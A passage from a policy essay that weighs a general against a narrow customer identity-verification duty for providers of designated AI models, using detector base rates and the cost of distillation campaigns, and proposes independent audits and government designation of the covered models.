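| Abusers among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Abusers caught by the 99% detector | 990 | 99 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 99,990 | 99 |
| Practical depth of the check | An ID document and a selfie | Owners, security measures and a call to the client |

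Half of the detector's flags are now right, even though the detector is no better than before, because abusers make up a larger share of the people being checked. Abusers may avoid a model that requires a thorough identity check, which could lower that share. In that case, the identity check would have deterred them, and the provider would still have only about 100 false alarms to review.

The main argument for the general duty is that the narrow one would not cover the distillation campaigns, which used ordinary accounts. If every account needed a different verified person, the operators in the Alibaba case would have needed about 25,000 people. If each accomplice charged $20 to sit for a selfie, that would add $500,000 and nearly double the cost of the campaign in the example. A company training a rival model could probably afford this, though keeping 25,000 accomplices quiet would be harder.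 The general duty would create this modest obstacle by making millions of honest customers hand over their documents. Linking accounts by payment method or timing would burden those customers less.

For these reasons, the case for the narrow duty is stronger. It would require anyone selling access to a designated model, including resellers and cloud platforms, to verify the identity of each customer organisation and its owners, confirm what the organisation will use the model for, and repeat the checks if the owners or the purpose changed. An auditor whom the provider neither chose nor paid could then compare the list of approved customers with the accounts that used the model.

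The provider should not decide the designation alone, because it could avoid the duty to check identities by rating its own model as less dangerous. A government testing institute could make the decision, with a right of appeal. The institute should also review each designation regularly, perhaps every six months, and end it when an open-weight model that can do the same work is available.
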